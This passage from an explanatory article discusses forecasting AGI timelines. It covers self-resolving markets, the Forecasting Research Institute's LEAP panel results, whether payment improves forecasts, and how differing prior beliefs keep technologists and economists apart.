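- Given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
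- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

How many later participants are needed depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each has a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. By the formula in the proof, 21 of them are enough to ensure that Farah's lie shifts the final forecast she expects by less than one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

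Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets rely on nearly the same assumptions. But when a failed assumption makes the price wrong in an ordinary market, the event eventually corrects the price. At least two of the assumptions fit AGI forecasts poorly. People who have all read the same benchmark results don't have independent evidence, so 149 of them together may know little more than ten would. They also start from very different probabilities.

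*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that a self-resolving market is a bubble, since the contract has no value apart from what later participants will say. It describes researchers who ran a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, then settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. However, the traders had believed the real results would decide their payments, so its success isn't evidence for self-resolving markets. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the few experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

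### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this will happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this purpose as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

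- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Asking separately whether and when this will happen avoids the confusion between "by that date" and "ever" that affects many bets. Because the median year assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong.

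| Year | Experts' chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. Even so, the panel clearly gives AGI before 2030 a much lower probability than the 71% that Kalshi's price implied for an announcement of it.

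The panel may be underestimating AI again. The survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a human expert and still be completed by AI at a given success rate. The median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

Events seem to be changing people's minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, participants twice rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

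In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, so these figures aren't comparable with the extinction forecasts from 2022.

Asking people to predict a panel's opinion can also confuse readers. One early LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" answers 30%, though she may think it almost impossible that most panelists will choose it. The institute at first presented such answers as the probability of each outcome. After readers objected, it corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

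### Whether payment changes the answers

The 2021 experiment is the best evidence that payment helps. Prizes for accuracy worth only about $1.20 per person on average improved the typical participant's best estimates by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the control group. People competing for the prizes also spent a few minutes longer on the survey. But the questions were about the end of the same month. A few more minutes of reading can easily improve a forecast of the oil price a few weeks away, but may do nothing for a forecast of AGI in 2060.

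Nobody can measure before 2100 whether payment makes forecasts for that year more accurate, but researchers could already test whether payment changes the forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for such questions, but accept that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. They think even such gains would be very valuable if they led to better policies.

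According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the 560 people surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* received hourly rates. This gave them a reason to spend time on the questions, but they earned the same whatever they answered. The survey's median forecast of 2.5% growth therefore doesn't show what they would have predicted if their pay had depended on accuracy.

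Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) says that the two groups remain far apart "even when incentivized to find common ground". Such an incentive rewards agreement rather than accuracy. It may still have narrowed the gap, but to find out, researchers would have to compare the participants with a similar group that had the same discussion without the incentive.

Asterisk suggests that the two sides may differ in their starting beliefs rather than in their beliefs about AI. Morningstar's summary of the growth survey is consistent with this, since 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but their growth forecasts stayed close to the historical trend.

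Suppose an economist starts with a 1% credence in explosive growth and a technologist starts with 50%. They see a result that both consider ten times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The economist's credence rises to 9% and the technologist's to 91%. They agree about what the result means, and paying them to report honestly would reveal the gap between their credences but not close it. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise them to about 50% and 99%.
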